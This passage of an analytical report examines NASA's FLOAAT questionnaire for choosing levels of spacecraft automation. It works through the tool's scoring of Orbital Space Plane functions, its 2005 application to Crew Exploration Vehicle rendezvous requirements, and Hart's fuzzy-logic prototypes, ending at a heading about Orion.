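Proud and colleagues print neither the weights nor anyone's answers, so outsiders cannot reproduce a score. But the printed results contain a strong clue to how the spreadsheet worked. All 137 cost/benefit limits are multiples of one-eighth, rounded to two decimal places. This is what 14 equally weighted questions would produce if each answer earned from 0 to 4 points and the spreadsheet stretched the total over levels 1 to 8:

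cost/benefit limit = 1 + 7 × (points ÷ 56)

Most of the trust limits fit the same formula with 17 questions and a maximum of 68 points. The printed form has 19 trust questions. The two extra questions are probably the ones on override and on consistent output, which seem to set ceilings instead of adding points. With one exception, the trust limits that don't fit the formula are exactly 3.00, 4.00 or 6.00, as they would be if ceilings had set them.

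Other weights could produce the same pattern, but equal weights are the simplest explanation. If the team used equal weights, the number of lines of code counted as much as crew safety.

### Two functions, two different limits

Two functions from the team's results show how the rule works.

| | Function 41 | Function 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Trajectory Shaping for Insufficient Abort Coverage | Ground Inputs |
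| Flight phase | Before launch | Ascent |
| Category | Decide | Observe |
| Trust limit | 4.91 | 4.00 |
| Cost/benefit limit | 3.88 | 7.38 |
| Lower limit | 3.88 | 4.00 |

Function 41 is deciding how to reshape a planned trajectory that leaves the crew without enough safe ways to abort. People would trust more automation for this function than is worth paying for. One reason may be the cost of verification, which the questionnaire's notes give as very high for trajectory shaping because there are infinitely many possible answers and scenarios. The work also takes place before launch, when people may have time to do it themselves.

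The team could build the function at 3.88, or reduce the costs and increase the benefits until the cost/benefit limit reached 4.91. For example, engineers might restrict the software to a small set of trajectories prepared in advance, which would leave fewer cases to verify. If the formula above is right, moving one answer by one step raises the limit by 0.125, so closing the gap would take nine steps. Teaching people to trust the software more would not change the recommendation.

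Even building the function at 3.88 raises a problem, because the paper gives no rule for rounding. At Decide 3, the human's ranking of the options prevails, and at Decide 4 the computer's does, so the rounding rule would determine whose ranking prevails. Rounding down makes sense for a trust limit, since rounding up would exceed what people trust. But the cost/benefit limit is supposed to be the best level, not a maximum, so rounding to the nearest level might be better.

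Trust limits how far function 64 can be automated. Judging by its name, the function collects information sent up from the ground during launch. Its cost/benefit limit of 7.38 corresponds to Observe 7, where the crew would see only a sign that the program was running. Its trust limit of 4.00 corresponds to Observe 4, where the computer displays everything and highlights what is relevant. A simple average of the two limits would be 5.69, well above the level people would trust.

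In this case the team could settle for level 4, or use test projects and user education to raise the trust limit toward 7.38. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues suggest in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that a long history of use may be the most effective source of trust in complex software. But they observe that NASA usually considers intelligent control software too risky to fly, so the software has little chance to build such a history. Hart, who found that trust is most often the limiting factor, suggests getting around this by introducing a function at a level where a human still checks the results, then raising the level as people become familiar with it.

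However, familiarity might not be enough for function 64. Of the 30 Observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which looks like a ceiling. Level 4 is also the highest Observe level at which the human can see all the data. The likely cause is the override question, since people who cannot see all the data may not know when to override. If so, better training would not raise the score. The team would first have to decide that the function could do without an override.

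### Does a score of 5 mean level 5?

Proud and colleagues intended the scores to correspond directly to the scales but had not yet shown that they did. They say they still had to calibrate the calculation so that a score of 5 would match level 5. Until then, they considered the scores useful mainly for showing that one function leans toward more automation than another.

This admission weakens the minimum rule as well. Choosing the lower limit makes sense only if a 4 for trust and a 4 for cost/benefit represent the same amount of automation. If the cost/benefit scores were all slightly more than one level too low, trust would be what limited function 41, and the team would be working on the wrong problem. For function 64, the error would have to exceed three levels to reverse the result, so that diagnosis is much safer.

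The team planned to calibrate and validate the tool with test cases, but did not explain how they would know the right level for each case. Existing Shuttle functions could show how NASA operated at the time, but SMART's designers wanted to change that. A better test is to build a function at the recommended level and try it out, as Hart later did with two rendezvous tasks, but this takes far more work.

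The test pilots' scale also matured slowly. Cooper and Harper developed it over about twelve years, according to *A Technique for the Assessment of Flight Operability Characteristics* by Crocker, a NASA operations manager. Specifications for aircraft and spacecraft now commonly set minimum ratings, which Crocker says is because the ratings proved repeatable and engineers could trace them to features of the design. In 2003, the results of NASA's autonomy tool had not yet been shown to be repeatable or traceable to design features.

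### The people filling in the form

Proud and colleagues recognized that a person's background and biases could affect the answers. A programmer might consider a function easy to write, while a flight controller might remember times when a similar program gave a strange result. Their first remedy was to average the scores of several people. They thought the right mix of backgrounds probably mattered more than the number of people, and considered weighting answers by who gave them.

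Averaging can also mislead. Cooper and Harper regarded their scale as ordinal, meaning that the numbers rank aircraft but don't show that the steps between them are equal. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) quotes Cooper's warning against averaging ratings indiscriminately. He recommended reading the pilots' comments and finding out why their ratings differed. The same advice applies to NASA's questionnaire. If one engineer's answers lead to level 2 and another's to level 6, they may know different things about the function, which an average of 4 would not reveal.

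The team also proposes a space for comments beside each question, which would help more. Bailey and colleagues treat a pilot's comments as more important than the rating, because designers can learn from the comments what to fix. In the 2003 paper, the team suggests the comment space only as a possible way to find faults in the tool.

People filling in the questionnaire also need to know whose standards to apply. Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who, as a test evaluator, gave some aircraft a personal rating of 5 or 6 for landing approaches, which meant they were acceptable. The pilot later remarked that the airline's management would reject anything worse than 4½. Someone filling in NASA's form could just as easily switch between their own trust in a function and a guess at what the astronaut office would accept. Proud and colleagues wanted clearer wording, with an explicit reference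 point for every question and a definite date or milestone wherever time was involved. These changes would make the answers easier to compare, but they would not by themselves tell people whose trust to estimate.

The form is also tiring to complete for many functions. At 33 questions per function, one person would have to give 4,521 answers to score the 137 functions in the team's results. Seven functions concerning flight rules received the same pair of scores. They may be that similar, or someone may have stopped looking for differences. The team proposed making the form quicker to use, statistically analyzing the answers to find questions that were not working, and appointing a group to manage the questions and results.

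The hardest gap to fill was the cost of maintaining the software after the spacecraft entered service. The team wanted to add questions about it but found that people's experience with software varied too much for them to give even a subjective estimate. These costs can be large. Crocker warns that if engineers have to recompile the flight software to change a single setting, the change can take months or years, and operators have to work around the problem in the meantime. Omitting these costs may make the cost/benefit limit too high. But the questionnaire also omits what NASA would save by employing fewer flight controllers, which could make the limit too low.

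## What levels did the tool give the 137 functions of a space plane?

Most of the functions scored near the middle of the eight-level scales. Proud and colleagues used the tool on SMART, their prototype flight manager for the Orbital Space Plane. For each function they printed a trust limit, a cost/benefit limit and the lower of the two. If the decimals are ignored, the lower limit is level 2 for one function, level 3 for 22, level 4 for 57, level 5 for 41 and level 6 for 16. No function is at level 1, 7 or 8. The 120 functions at levels 3 to 5 are in the band where the computer works together with a human.

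The highest score, 6.87, is for commanding the secondary engines to fire during the climb to orbit. At Act 6, the computer fires the engines without asking and then tells the human, who can override it afterwards.

The lowest score, 2.88, is for diagnosing the effects of a degraded system in orbit. At Orient 2, people lead the analysis and the computer only backs them up. The ratio of cost to benefit kept the score down, as the trust limit was 4.71. This is possibly because programmers would have had to turn many flight rules into software. According to a note beside the function's name, the flight rules written by humans "live here". A space plane built to the score would have left this work mostly to people, as Apollo did.

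Trust limits kept every function below level 7. Eleven functions have a cost/benefit limit of 7 or more, nine of them during ascent, but no trust limit is higher than 6.87. Rounding to the nearest whole number would raise three functions past their trust limits to level 7, where people see less than at level 6.

Proud and colleagues concluded that cost, benefit and trust limit real systems to intermediate levels of automation. Their results fit this conclusion, but the scoring method also tends to produce middle levels. If the questionnaire weights its answers equally, as the printed scores suggest, a function needs 48 of 56 points to reach a cost/benefit limit of 7, so it has to score well on almost every question. Functions that are cheap to automate but not very useful, or useful but expensive, end up in the middle.

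### Four levels for one emergency

In a pad abort, an escape system pulls the crew away from a dangerous rocket on the launch pad. NASA was testing engines and parachutes for such a system at the time. In NASA's *Engine, parachute tests pave way for launch escape* (2003), the project's manager called it the agency's first since Apollo. The table shows the scores of SMART's four pad abort functions, one in each OODA category.

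| Pad abort function | Category | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decision | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Execution | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

With the decimals dropped again, the computer would gather all the data and display everything, highlighting what is relevant (Observe 4). It would predict what was about to happen and interpret the danger, while a human followed the interpretation as a backup (Orient 5). It would then rank the options by itself and show the whole ranking with its reasons (Decide 5). Finally, it would start the escape without waiting for approval or a veto, and tell the human what it had done (Act 6).

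Nobody would have to act between the first sign of trouble and the escape. People could watch the computer's reasoning, but they might not have time to stop it. The override at Act 6 comes after the computer has acted, and it cannot undo an escape. Engineers would therefore have to prevent false alarms mainly through the evaluation and decision functions.

The questionnaire's notes help to explain the high cost/benefit limits by giving examples of two answers that favor automation. The notes describe pad abort decisions as highly critical to crew safety, and checking whether an abort is necessary as highly repetitive because the computer has to do it on every cycle.

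Monitoring has the highest cost/benefit limit of the four functions and the lowest trust limit. Its score of 4.00 would not necessarily slow the escape, because the computer already gathers the data at Observe 4. But stopping at that level means the computer has to display all the data and someone has to watch it.

Propellant management during ascent also has a function in each category, but its scores do not rise steadily. Determining how much propellant is left scored 4.00, predicting its use 5.12, allocating it 4.09 and carrying out the plan 6.00. At Decide 4, people would still rank the ways to allocate propellant themselves, but the computer's ranking would prevail. Saving propellant for one part of a mission can leave less for another, whereas a pad abort has one overriding purpose. According to the questionnaire's notes, designers would probably need a long time to work out how to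 balance the propellant needs of different flight phases.

### Why ascent scored highest

Proud and colleagues reported two trends. The first was that functions in ascent tended to be more automated than those in other phases, which they considered reasonable because time is so short. They did not publish averages, so the ones below were calculated for this report from their printed scores. Because the scores were uncalibrated, the averages are only a rough guide.

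| Phase | Functions | Average trust limit | Average cost/benefit limit | Average lower limit | Trust limit is lower | Cost/benefit limit is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelaunch | 55 | 4.94 | 5.45 | 4.80 | 39 | 15 |
| Ascent | 23 | 5.59 | 6.57 | 5.53 | 21 | 2 |
| Orbit | 33 | 4.81 | 4.46 | 4.24 | 9 | 23 |
| Entry | 26 | 4.59 | 5.11 | 4.45 | 16 | 10 |
| All | 137 | 4.95 | 5.33 | 4.72 | 85 | 50 |

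The two limits are equal for one prelaunch function and one orbit function.

Ascent has the highest average level by a wide margin. It also has the highest average for orienting, deciding and acting separately, so the mix of functions doesn't explain its lead. Its highest-scoring decision is "Prioritize Flight Modes", at 6.56. At Decide 6, the computer would do all the ranking and show people a shortlist with reasons. If the flight modes include aborts, this was a large change from the Shuttle, on which people alone made the final choice of abort.

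Two Act functions in the ascent list offer the best evidence that urgency affects the level of autonomy. Proud and colleagues scored SMART's time-critical commands separately from commands that were not time-critical. The time-critical commands have a cost/benefit limit of 6.63 and the others 5.00, while the trust limits are almost the same, at 6.25 and 6.04. At these scores, the computer would carry out a time-critical command and report it afterwards, but would allow time for a veto before carrying out the others.

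Time pressure does not fully explain the levels, because entry scored more than a level lower than ascent even though the questionnaire's notes describe both as phases in which decisions may be necessary within milliseconds. Part of the explanation is that "entry" includes a lot of planning. Judging by their names, 14 of its 26 functions come before the deorbit burn, which slows the craft so that it falls back to Earth. The cost/benefit limits of these 14 functions average 4.84, compared with 5.42 for the 12 functions from the burn onward. The average trust limit is instead higher for the earlier functions, at 4.67 compared with 4.50. As a result, trust is the lower limit for six of the 14 earlier functions and ten of the 12 later ones.

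The three lowest trust limits in the set, all 3.00, also belong to entry functions. They are for evaluating deorbit priorities, setting a "pre-pullout" target and optimizing the descent trajectory. These may be ceilings for functions whose output the team did not expect to be consistent.

In orbit, cost and benefit matter more than trust. The average trust limit there is close to the prelaunch average, but the average cost/benefit limit is a full level lower. People often have time to do the work themselves, so automating it brings less benefit. But if the answers have equal weight, the one about available time can change the cost/benefit limit by at most half a level. Orbit is 2.1 levels below ascent, so the answers to several other questions must differ too.

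Proud and colleagues said their trial on the Orbital Space Plane produced expected results, such as higher automation for ascent than for orbit. This is a modest success for the tool, because the questionnaire already treats a lack of time as a reason to automate, so the team had partly built the expected result into it.

### Is deciding the least automated kind of work?

The printed scores do not support the second trend the team reported, that deciding tended to be the least automated kind of function in each phase. The table shows the average lower limit for each category, with the number of functions in brackets.

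| Category | Prelaunch | Ascent | Orbit | Entry | All phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 4.00 (17) | 4.00 (3) | 4.00 (5) | 3.96 (5) | 3.99 (30) |
| Orient | 5.27 (18) | 5.73 (9) | 4.51 (16) | 4.75 (11) | 5.02 (54) |
| Decide | 4.88 (14) | 5.67 (6) | 3.97 (12) | 4.12 (7) | 4.58 (39) |
| Act | 5.51 (6) | 5.91 (5) | None | 4.92 (3) | 5.53 (14) |

Observing is lower than deciding in every phase except orbit, where the difference is only 0.03. The claim is true of all four phases only if observing is left out. Even then, deciding and orienting differ very little during ascent, and that difference depends on a single function, the allocation of propellant. Proud and colleagues do not say how they made the comparison.

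They also do not explain why 29 of the 30 Observe functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00. The Orient scores support the idea that the override question caused this limit. Thirteen of the 54 Orient functions have a trust limit of exactly 6.00, and none has a higher one. Orient 6 is the highest level at which people see all the computer's results, and Observe 4 is the highest level at which they see all the data, so one rule about what a person must be able to see would produce both patterns.

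Without the ceiling, observing might have looked like one of the best candidates for automation. Its cost/benefit limits average 5.60, below acting at 5.77 but above orienting at 5.39 and deciding at 4.89. The low scores for observing are therefore not evidence that the team thought computers were bad at monitoring a spacecraft, or that the work wasn't worth automating.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applied NASA's scales to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats and reached nearly the opposite arrangement. The team first designed one interface with every category at level 4 and another with every category at level 6. Two experts in naval operations tried both and had no clear preference. The team then mixed the levels and showed the result to two more experts, who preferred different levels for different steps. In the mixed design, the computer gathers, filters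 and ranks the data at level 6, but a human keeps control of safety-critical actions.

Four experts are too few to settle the matter, and the two jobs are very different. A pad abort has to happen quickly to save the crew, whereas a naval commander may want to keep a boat from escalating a conflict. But van Tuijn and colleagues also let the operator call up detailed data. NASA's Observe scale has no such option, so the SMART team could keep all the data available to people only by staying at level 4 or below.

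Proud and colleagues attributed the supposedly low scores for deciding to NASA's history. They reasoned that people had always made most of the decisions in human spaceflight, so automating them would require the largest leap in trust. Hart likewise found that decision-making was the least automated part of Shuttle rendezvous. The scores partly support this explanation. The average trust limit for deciding is 4.85, lower than for orienting (5.33) or acting (5.82). But deciding also has the lowest cost/benefit limits of any category, and these set the recommendation for 19 of the 39 Decide functions. They include 11 of the 12 in orbit, where teaching crews and controllers to trust the software would not have raised the recommended level for those 11.

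Overall, trust is the lower limit for 85 functions and cost/benefit for 50, which fits Hart's later remark that trust is most often the limiting factor. However, 38 of the 85 trust limits are at an apparent ceiling of 3.00, 4.00 or 6.00, which training would probably not raise. That leaves 47 functions that more trust could help, slightly fewer than the 50 limited by cost or lack of benefit.

The Decide levels also depend on the rounding rule, which the 2003 paper leaves out. Twelve of the 39 scores are between 3.75 and 3.88. Rounding down gives level 3, where the human's ranking prevails, and rounding to the nearest level gives 4, where the computer's does. Nine of the 12 functions are in orbit, including setting the objectives and constraints for the spacecraft's trajectory and for the direction it points. Only one Decide function in orbit, resolving conflicts between the trajectory and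 the pointing plan, is clearly nearer to level 3, with a score of 3.38.

### One form for each function?

Judging by the scores, the team may have filled in just one questionnaire per function. If it had averaged the forms of two or more people, many of the cost/benefit limits would have fallen between the steps of one-eighth of a level. Proud and colleagues recommended averaging but apparently had not yet done it, unless several people agreed on each answer.

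This matters most for comparisons between phases, because different people may have scored them. Most orbit functions have names in lowercase shorthand, and one name ends with a question mark, while the names for the other phases read like formal titles. This suggests but doesn't prove that a different person wrote the orbit list. With equal weights, someone who answered every cost/benefit question one step less favorably than a colleague would produce limits 1.75 levels lower, which would account for most of the gap between ascent and orbit. The two kinds of ascent command are safer to compare, since the same person probably scored both.

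## What happened when the tool was applied to the Crew Exploration Vehicle?

The engineers added a second scale to the tool. In 2005 they used the tool to write 21 requirements for how the Crew Exploration Vehicle would meet and dock with other spacecraft, and they recommended using it for the rest of the vehicle. Jeremy Hart, who had helped to create the tool, then tested two of the recommended levels by building prototype software for each, but only one prototype reached its level.

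The Crew Exploration Vehicle, later named Orion, had a harder mission than the Orbital Space Plane. Hart lists three requirements that left less work for people, especially those in Houston. The capsule had to dock at the space station with nobody aboard the capsule, bring a crew home without any contact with the ground, and be able to fly with one crew member. NASA also wanted it to go to the Moon and eventually help people reach Mars, where radio delays would slow every exchange with Mission Control. As Goodman and Brazzel point out, NASA had never required Gemini, Apollo or the Shuttle to dock automatically.

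The 2003 tool had no way to express a return without contact, because it counted astronauts and flight controllers alike as "human".

### A scale for the ground and the spacecraft

FLOAAT version 4.0 keeps the eight-level scales but labels them as measures of automation. It adds a five-level scale for autonomy, which also rates observing, orienting, deciding and acting separately. At autonomy level 1, the ground has complete authority over a function. At level 5, the spacecraft, including its astronauts, has complete authority, and at the levels in between the two share it.

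Working out how long a crew could delay a burn, one of the tasks Hart later automated, shows why the tool needed both scales. The table gives four ways to do it. The autonomy ratings are illustrative and assume that either the ground or the spacecraft has full authority.

| Who works out the longest delay | Automation (Decide) | Autonomy (Decide) |
|---|---|---|
| A flight controller in Houston, using a trajectory program | 2 | 1 |
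| Software in Houston, with a flight controller as backup | 4 | 1 |
| An astronaut, using a trajectory program on a laptop | 2 | 5 |
| Software on the spacecraft, with an astronaut as backup | 4 | 5 |

The flight controller and the astronaut with the laptop have the same automation rating, but if the radio failed, only the astronaut could still do the job.

Real flights also used arrangements between the two extremes. Under the Shuttle's flight rules, crews used the ground's calculations for every burn until a correction burn late in the rendezvous. For that burn and the one that began the final approach, the ground and the Shuttle both calculated a solution, and the Shuttle's took priority.

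Orion would have GPS and more computing power than the Shuttle. Goodman and Brazzel explain that Constellation, Orion's program, therefore renamed the early "ground-targeted phase" of a rendezvous the "absolute navigation phase".

Although FLOAAT rates automation and autonomy separately, designers of a small capsule cannot choose them independently. If they moved a calculation from Houston to the cabin and left it at Decide 2, an astronaut would have to do a flight controller's work in addition to their own. Hart therefore expected onboard computers to supply much of the new autonomy.

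### The 2005 study

The Johnson Space Center ran a pilot study of FLOAAT while NASA was writing the capsule's early requirements. Hart, Ryan Proud and Joshua Hardy wrote the final report, dated August 2005. Proud and Hart presented the tool the following month at an aerospace conference in Arlington, Virginia.

The team began with requirements that did not specify whether an astronaut, a computer or both would do the work. For example, one required "the CEV Systems" to decide during a rendezvous whether to keep or change the current trajectory plan. Other requirements for the same job covered monitoring the spacecraft's state, calculating whether the trajectory was still healthy, and carrying out any change.

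Specialists answered the questionnaire for each function, and the team converted their answers into levels of automation and autonomy. For comparison, the team also recorded the levels NASA was using at the time for Shuttle and space station rendezvous, with the documents that supported each rating, and the levels that the new vehicle's preliminary requirements already implied.

Finally, the team rewrote the requirements to specify who had the authority to decide, and the specialists checked that the new wording kept the original intent. In one example from Hart, the human and the computer both perform the task, and the computer is prime. The study produced 21 requirements of this kind.

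Turning the levels into requirements was an advance on the 2003 trial, which had given the space plane's functions scores such as 3.88 with no rule for rounding them. To write a requirement, the team must settle on one arrangement and state it in words that engineers can design to and test. Hart writes that FLOAAT's scores map directly onto the scales, which Proud and colleagues had not yet been able to show in 2003, but he doesn't describe how the team calibrated them.

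The recommended level of automation was higher than the Shuttle's for almost all the rendezvous functions. This is weak evidence that the questionnaire worked, because NASA had already decided that the capsule must dock by itself. Comparing the recommended levels with those implied by the new requirements was a stricter test. If the questionnaire had suggested that people would trust a computer only as a backup for a function that had to run on an empty spacecraft, NASA would have had to change the requirement or find a way to increase people's trust in the computer.

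The capsule's different kinds of flight also made it harder to assign each function a single level. At Decide 4, both the computer and a person rank the options. That person would have to be on the ground during an uncrewed flight, but on board during a return without contact with the ground. If an uncrewed capsule lost contact, no person could rank the options.

The study evaluated FLOAAT and led to improvements to the tool and a recommendation to use it to develop the capsule's automation and autonomy requirements. The recommendation was not independent, because two of the tool's creators helped write the final report. The study showed that a team could use a questionnaire to produce a usable set of requirements, but it could not show that the levels were right, because nobody had yet built anything at those levels.

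### Choosing two decisions to automate

Hart took up that problem for his master's thesis at Texas A&M University, which he wrote on a NASA fellowship. He planned to build a few rendezvous functions at the levels FLOAAT recommended, compare them with the Shuttle's methods, and judge from the results whether the levels were accurate.

He looked for functions whose recommended autonomy level was higher than the Shuttle's. Each function also needed written procedures, existing programs to supply the trajectory data, and an artificial intelligence technique that was likely to work. Shuttle rendezvous experts helped him choose. These criteria are sensible for a thesis, but they favor success because they exclude the functions most likely to be too hard to program.

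Hart chose two requirements, both Decide functions. The Shuttle performed both at level 2, with the computer as a tool, and the recommended level for both was 4, with the computer's answer prevailing. Hart took one narrow task from each requirement. "Decide which abort plan is necessary" became finding the longest acceptable delay for a single burn. "Decide whether to continue on the current trajectory plan" became judging whether the spacecraft would be in a good enough position to start its final approach.

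Hart tested only the level of automation. He left out the five-level autonomy scale because NASA had not yet designed the control center or the capsule's displays in enough detail.

### Teaching a computer what "slightly" means

Flight controllers' procedures contain phrases such as "just slightly outside limits". An ordinary program cannot follow such an instruction until someone replaces "slightly" with a number, and then two nearly equal values on either side of that number produce completely different answers.

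Hart rejected neural networks, which learn from examples, because they are poor at following written rules and need retraining when procedures change. In an experiment he cites, a network designed to trigger aborts for a robotic Mars lander detected the need to abort in cases like those in its training but missed it in different ones. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules gathered from specialists, suited the written procedures better but treated every condition as either true or false.

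Fuzzy logic also uses if-then rules, but a condition can be partly true. Hart illustrates it with a program that predicts the temperature in College Station, Texas, from the time of year. Its rules include "if it is spring, it is warm" and "if it is summer, it is hot". The program centers "warm" on 65 degrees Fahrenheit and "hot" on 95. The end of April is partly spring and partly summer, so both rules partly apply. The program draws a curve for each outcome, cuts it off at a height set by how fully its rule applies, and joins the two shapes. The answer is the center of the combined shape, 82.8 degrees. By the end of July only the summer rule applies, and the answer is 95.4 degrees.

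The technique appealed to flight controllers because they could read the rules and see why the software had reached its answer. Its main drawback is that the number of rules grows quickly with each new input. Hart thought the technique was suitable for individual tasks but not for running a whole rendezvous.

### How long can a burn wait?

A fault on either spacecraft can force a crew to delay a burn. The engines then fire at a different point in the orbit, which changes the spacecraft's path, and correcting it takes extra propellant. For most burns, the delay must be less than five minutes.

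Hart automated this calculation for the burn that sets how quickly the Shuttle catches up with the space station. After a delayed burn, the Shuttle still had to stay at least 4 nautical miles from the station until its final approach began.

The crew could delay the burn in two ways. In an "inertial" delay, the Shuttle keeps pointing in the direction planned for the original burn time, fixed relative to the stars. Its direction relative to the horizon drifts by about 4 degrees a minute as it circles the Earth, so after two minutes the engines point about 8 degrees away from the planned angle. In an "LVLH" ("local vertical, local horizontal") delay, the Shuttle turns to make up for the drift. Flight controllers preferred the inertial method because it was easier for the crew. They would recommend the LVLH method if it allowed about two more minutes or saved a significant amount of propellant.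 Hart expressed that amount as a change in speed of roughly 10 feet per second.

The software works much as a flight controller does. It tries a delay, calculates the resulting path and measures how far the path is from the 4-mile limit. For example, an inertial delay of 30 seconds leaves 2.7 nautical miles to spare, while a delay of 180 seconds exceeds the limit by 4.8 nautical miles. Fuzzy rules turn this distance into a correction. A large margin makes the next delay much longer, and a small violation makes it slightly shorter. The software stops when the correction is less than two seconds and the path respects the limit.

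Hart tested it on the rendezvous plan of STS-110, a Shuttle mission to the station in April 2002. He then ran 100 more cases, randomly varying the Shuttle's starting position and speed.

| | Inertial delay | LVLH delay |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay, worked out by hand | Slightly under 2 minutes | Slightly over 1 minute |
| Longest delay found by the prototype | 109 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Extra change in speed needed | 10.7 feet per second | 9.6 feet per second |
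| Attempts needed | 5 | 3 |
| Computing time | 5.4 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Average longest delay in 100 varied cases | 109 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Range in 100 varied cases | 88 to 128 seconds | 46 to 70 seconds |

A flight controller typically needed at least a few minutes for the same analysis. The prototype also gave a more exact answer, so the officer in charge of the maneuvers could choose how much safety margin to subtract. None of the paths in the 100 varied cases broke the 4-mile limit.

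A second set of fuzzy rules compared the two methods and produced a recommendation between −1 (inertial) and +1 (LVLH). The result for the planned trajectory was −0.33, which Hart calls a strong recommendation, although it is only a third of the way from 0 to −1. The software also chose the inertial method in all 100 varied cases. This was correct, since the inertial method always allowed the longer delay at a similar cost, but none of these flights tested whether the software would recommend the LVLH method when it should.

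The varied cases were also fairly close to the plan. Hart spread the starting positions with a standard deviation of 100 meters, but on real missions the burn could occur up to about 20 nautical miles from its usual location. He recommended testing those cases next.

Hart judged that the prototype met Decide 4 because the flight controller has the plots and costs needed to check the computer's answer or replace it with another.

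### Is the spacecraft in the right place?

The second prototype concerned the burn that puts the Shuttle on a course almost straight toward the station. If the Shuttle will be poorly positioned for the burn, the crew can fly an extra loop that brings it back to the same point for another try. Flight controllers decided whether a position was bad enough to justify the loop, and Hart notes that different controllers might disagree.

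His software gave each predicted position a severity from about 1 to 10, based on three considerations. One was an ellipse around the planned position that covers the normal spread of errors (three standard deviations). To compare a position with this ellipse, the software calculates:

position ratio = distance from the center to the spacecraft ÷ distance from the center to the edge along the same line

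A ratio below 1 means the spacecraft is inside the ellipse. The fuzzy rules classify the ratio using three overlapping categories: good, fair and poor. They rate a spacecraft exactly on the edge as one-quarter "fair" and three-fifths "poor", which gives a severity of 7.4.

The software also accounted for sunlight. A poor position changes the timing of a later correction burn, and if that burn happens more than 3 minutes early or 7 minutes late, the crew will have the wrong lighting for the rest of the approach. Hart treated this limit as more flexible, so a position exactly at the limit scores 6.6.

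The last consideration was trust in the navigation data, which a flight controller had to rate from 0 to 5. The lowest severity that any position could receive shows that this rating had a large effect on the result.

| Flight controller's rating of the navigation data | Lowest possible severity |
|---|---|
| 5 (precise) | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | About 5 |
| 2.5 (degraded) | About 6 |
| 1 | About 8 |
| 0 | 10 |

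Lowering the rating from 5 to 4 adds at least three points to the best possible score. Two flight controllers who disagreed about the navigation data could get very different answers for the same position, so the software moved much of the subjective judgment from the end of the process to the beginning.

According to Hart, a person had to supply the rating because the judgment behind it would be difficult, and often impractical, to turn into numbers. A controller judging the data considers how well the navigation has been performing and whether something has just disturbed the spacecraft's path, such as a dump of waste water that the computers have not yet taken into account. A person also had to decide how to respond to the severity score. Hart suggested that NASA could set a threshold for delaying the burn but did not propose one.

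The scoring also had problems. Hart ran it on a grid of positions 4 to 12 nautical miles from the station, and the results followed its rules. This shows that he programmed the rules correctly, but not that they match what controllers do. A flight controller who gave feedback on the prototype told him that in practice controllers accepted positions farther out than the software did. The software also gave the maximum severity to some positions inside both limits, probably because one rule treats a spacecraft as being in severe trouble if it is only "fair" on both position and lighting.

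Hart concluded that the function as a whole had stayed at Decide 2, the Shuttle's level, because a person still had to make judgments before and after the scoring.

### Was the recommended level accurate?

Hart concluded that his results confirmed the accuracy of the recommended level, though in the abstract he calls it only "reasonably accurate". Even that description is generous, given one success and one shortfall in two attempts.

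The shortfall has several possible explanations. The questionnaire may have recommended too high a level because it gave too little weight to information that only a person can judge. Hart favored this explanation and asked for future versions of FLOAAT to treat subjective inputs and outputs as a possible limit on automation. Another technique might have done better than fuzzy logic, although Hart doubted that any would solve the problem of subjective inputs. Or the function may have been too broad for a single rating. If the first or last explanation is right, the fault was in the tool or in how the team used it.

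The prototype's success shows that software can calculate a burn delay well enough to work at Decide 4, but not that 4 is the best level. Hart thought the prototype could probably support a higher one. He preferred 4 because users would need time to build trust and a human backup might catch unusual cases that the designers had not foreseen. Both are good reasons, but he had them before he built anything, and the experiment did not test either.

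Hart ran his prototypes on a laptop, so he could measure speed and precision but not whether people would notice a wrong answer in time to override it. A fairer test would have compared flight controllers' mistakes and workload as they used the software at levels 3, 4 and 5 in simulated emergencies. NASA already tested its flight rules in extensive simulations with people.

The recommended level was 4 for both functions, so the prototypes could not show whether FLOAAT can distinguish functions that need a lot of automation from those that need little. Each prototype also covered only part of its requirement. For example, choosing an abort plan can include working out a maneuver to break away from the station, and success with one burn delay is weak evidence that Decide 4 would suit that task too.

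Hart had a stake in the result because he had helped create the tool and worked on the study that recommended the levels. He also chose the functions, built the prototypes and judged which levels they had reached. He did report the failure plainly, and he called for more prototypes, noting that his two covered only a small part of rendezvous planning. But his evidence supports only the conclusion that Decide 4 was feasible for one well-defined calculation and not yet feasible for a decision that depended on a controller's feel for the data, which is narrower than the conclusion he drew.

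### Did NASA adopt FLOAAT?

Hart describes FLOAAT as proposed and recommended for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, but never as adopted. When he finished his thesis in 2007, NASA had not formally decided how to divide the capsule's work between its crew and its computers.

Later descriptions of Orion attribute its automation to what the vehicle had to do. *Orion GN&C Architecture for Increased Spacecraft Automation and Autonomy Capabilities* (King, Miotto and colleagues, 2008), a paper on guidance, navigation and control that Hart co-wrote, cites requirements for automated docking, launch aborts and burns to return to Earth. NASA slides on Orion's automation also give uncrewed flight and lower operating costs as reasons. The slides describe different levels of automation for the same burn, from fully automatic to hand-flown, but do not use FLOAAT's numbers.

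The slides define "automated" and "autonomous" almost exactly as Hart does. FLOAAT may have influenced these definitions, or its creators and the Orion team may have drawn on the same usage. The definitions alone don't show that anyone used the questionnaire to set Orion's requirements.

NASA engineers were also still proposing other methods. *Human/Automation Trade Methodology for the Moon, Mars and Beyond* (Korsmeyer, 2009) suggested comparing ways to operate a crewed mission by the kind of decision and when the crew would need it, and used greater independence for the Crew Exploration Vehicle as an example. Korsmeyer worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. One NASA center could have proposed a new method while another was using FLOAAT, so the paper is only weak evidence that the agency had no agreed standard four years after the Houston study.

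People outside the program did use the automation scales. *Lunar landing* (Hainley, 2011), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, analyzed six cases from shipping, aviation and spaceflight using what it calls the "Proud/Hart" scales and an earlier scale by Sheridan and Verplank. The thesis examined whether operators could move from one level of automation to another without losing control, losing track of the situation or becoming overloaded. FLOAAT did not address how people would cope with such changes in flight.

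## How does Orion divide work between crew, ground and software?

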